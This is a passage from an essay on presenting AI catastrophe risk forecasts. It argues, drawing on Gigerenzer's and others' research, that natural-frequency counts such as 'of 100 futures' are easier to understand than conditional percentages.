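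Readers can't always work out a forecaster's overall risk estimate from conditional figures. Most people in Lifland's thread, for example, gave a risk for each arrival period without saying how likely they thought each period was. Anyone reporting their answers can only warn readers that the overall risk is unknown.

Counts are the remedy with the most evidence. In the heart-attack question, asking about 100 men instead of percentages reduced the error rate from 65% to 25%. When students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%. This is a good reason to use both remedies together, as in the public's version in the table.

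However, counts don't eliminate the errors. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a review of many experiments in which 24% of people solved problems like the breast cancer one when given counts, compared with 4% when given probabilities. In a study of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that counts helped mainly those who were good with numbers. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* (Collins) examines a long dispute over whether counts eliminate such biases. These results support the more modest claim that counts make them less common. Readers of a well-written forecast may do better than the students did, because understanding a sentence in which someone else has done the arithmetic is easier than solving a problem.

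The type of count also matters. Two medical publications from 2011 reached opposite conclusions about whether "natural frequencies" help people understand risks, and Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, traces the conflict to different definitions of the term. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, natural frequencies start with one population and divide it into groups, as in "of 100 futures, 40 have AGI by 2070, and 8 of those 40 end in catastrophe". "Of every 100 futures with AGI by 2070, 20 end in catastrophe" also uses counts, but it omits how common such futures are and is no more informative than "20%". In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second experiment, percentages of a group worked no better than probabilities for a single case.

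One objection is that the future will happen only once, so there are no 1,000 futures to count. The same is true of tomorrow's weather, although meteorologists can look back at similar days. A woman in Athens told Gigerenzer and colleagues that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them tomorrow. That also fairly describes what an AI forecaster means, provided readers understand that the futures express a belief and that nobody has observed them.

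Counts also clarify claims that one condition multiplies the risk. Women often hear that breast cancer screening cuts the risk of dying from the disease by 25%, and many conclude that it saves 25 of every 100 women screened. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, explain that 3 of every 1,000 women screened die of breast cancer within 10 years, so the 25% reduction is about one death per 1,000. The institute's "roughly 5x increase" under rapid AI progress could describe a rise from 2 to 10 in 100 or from 2 to 10 in a million. Writing "from 2 in 100 to 10 in 100" would avoid the ambiguity.
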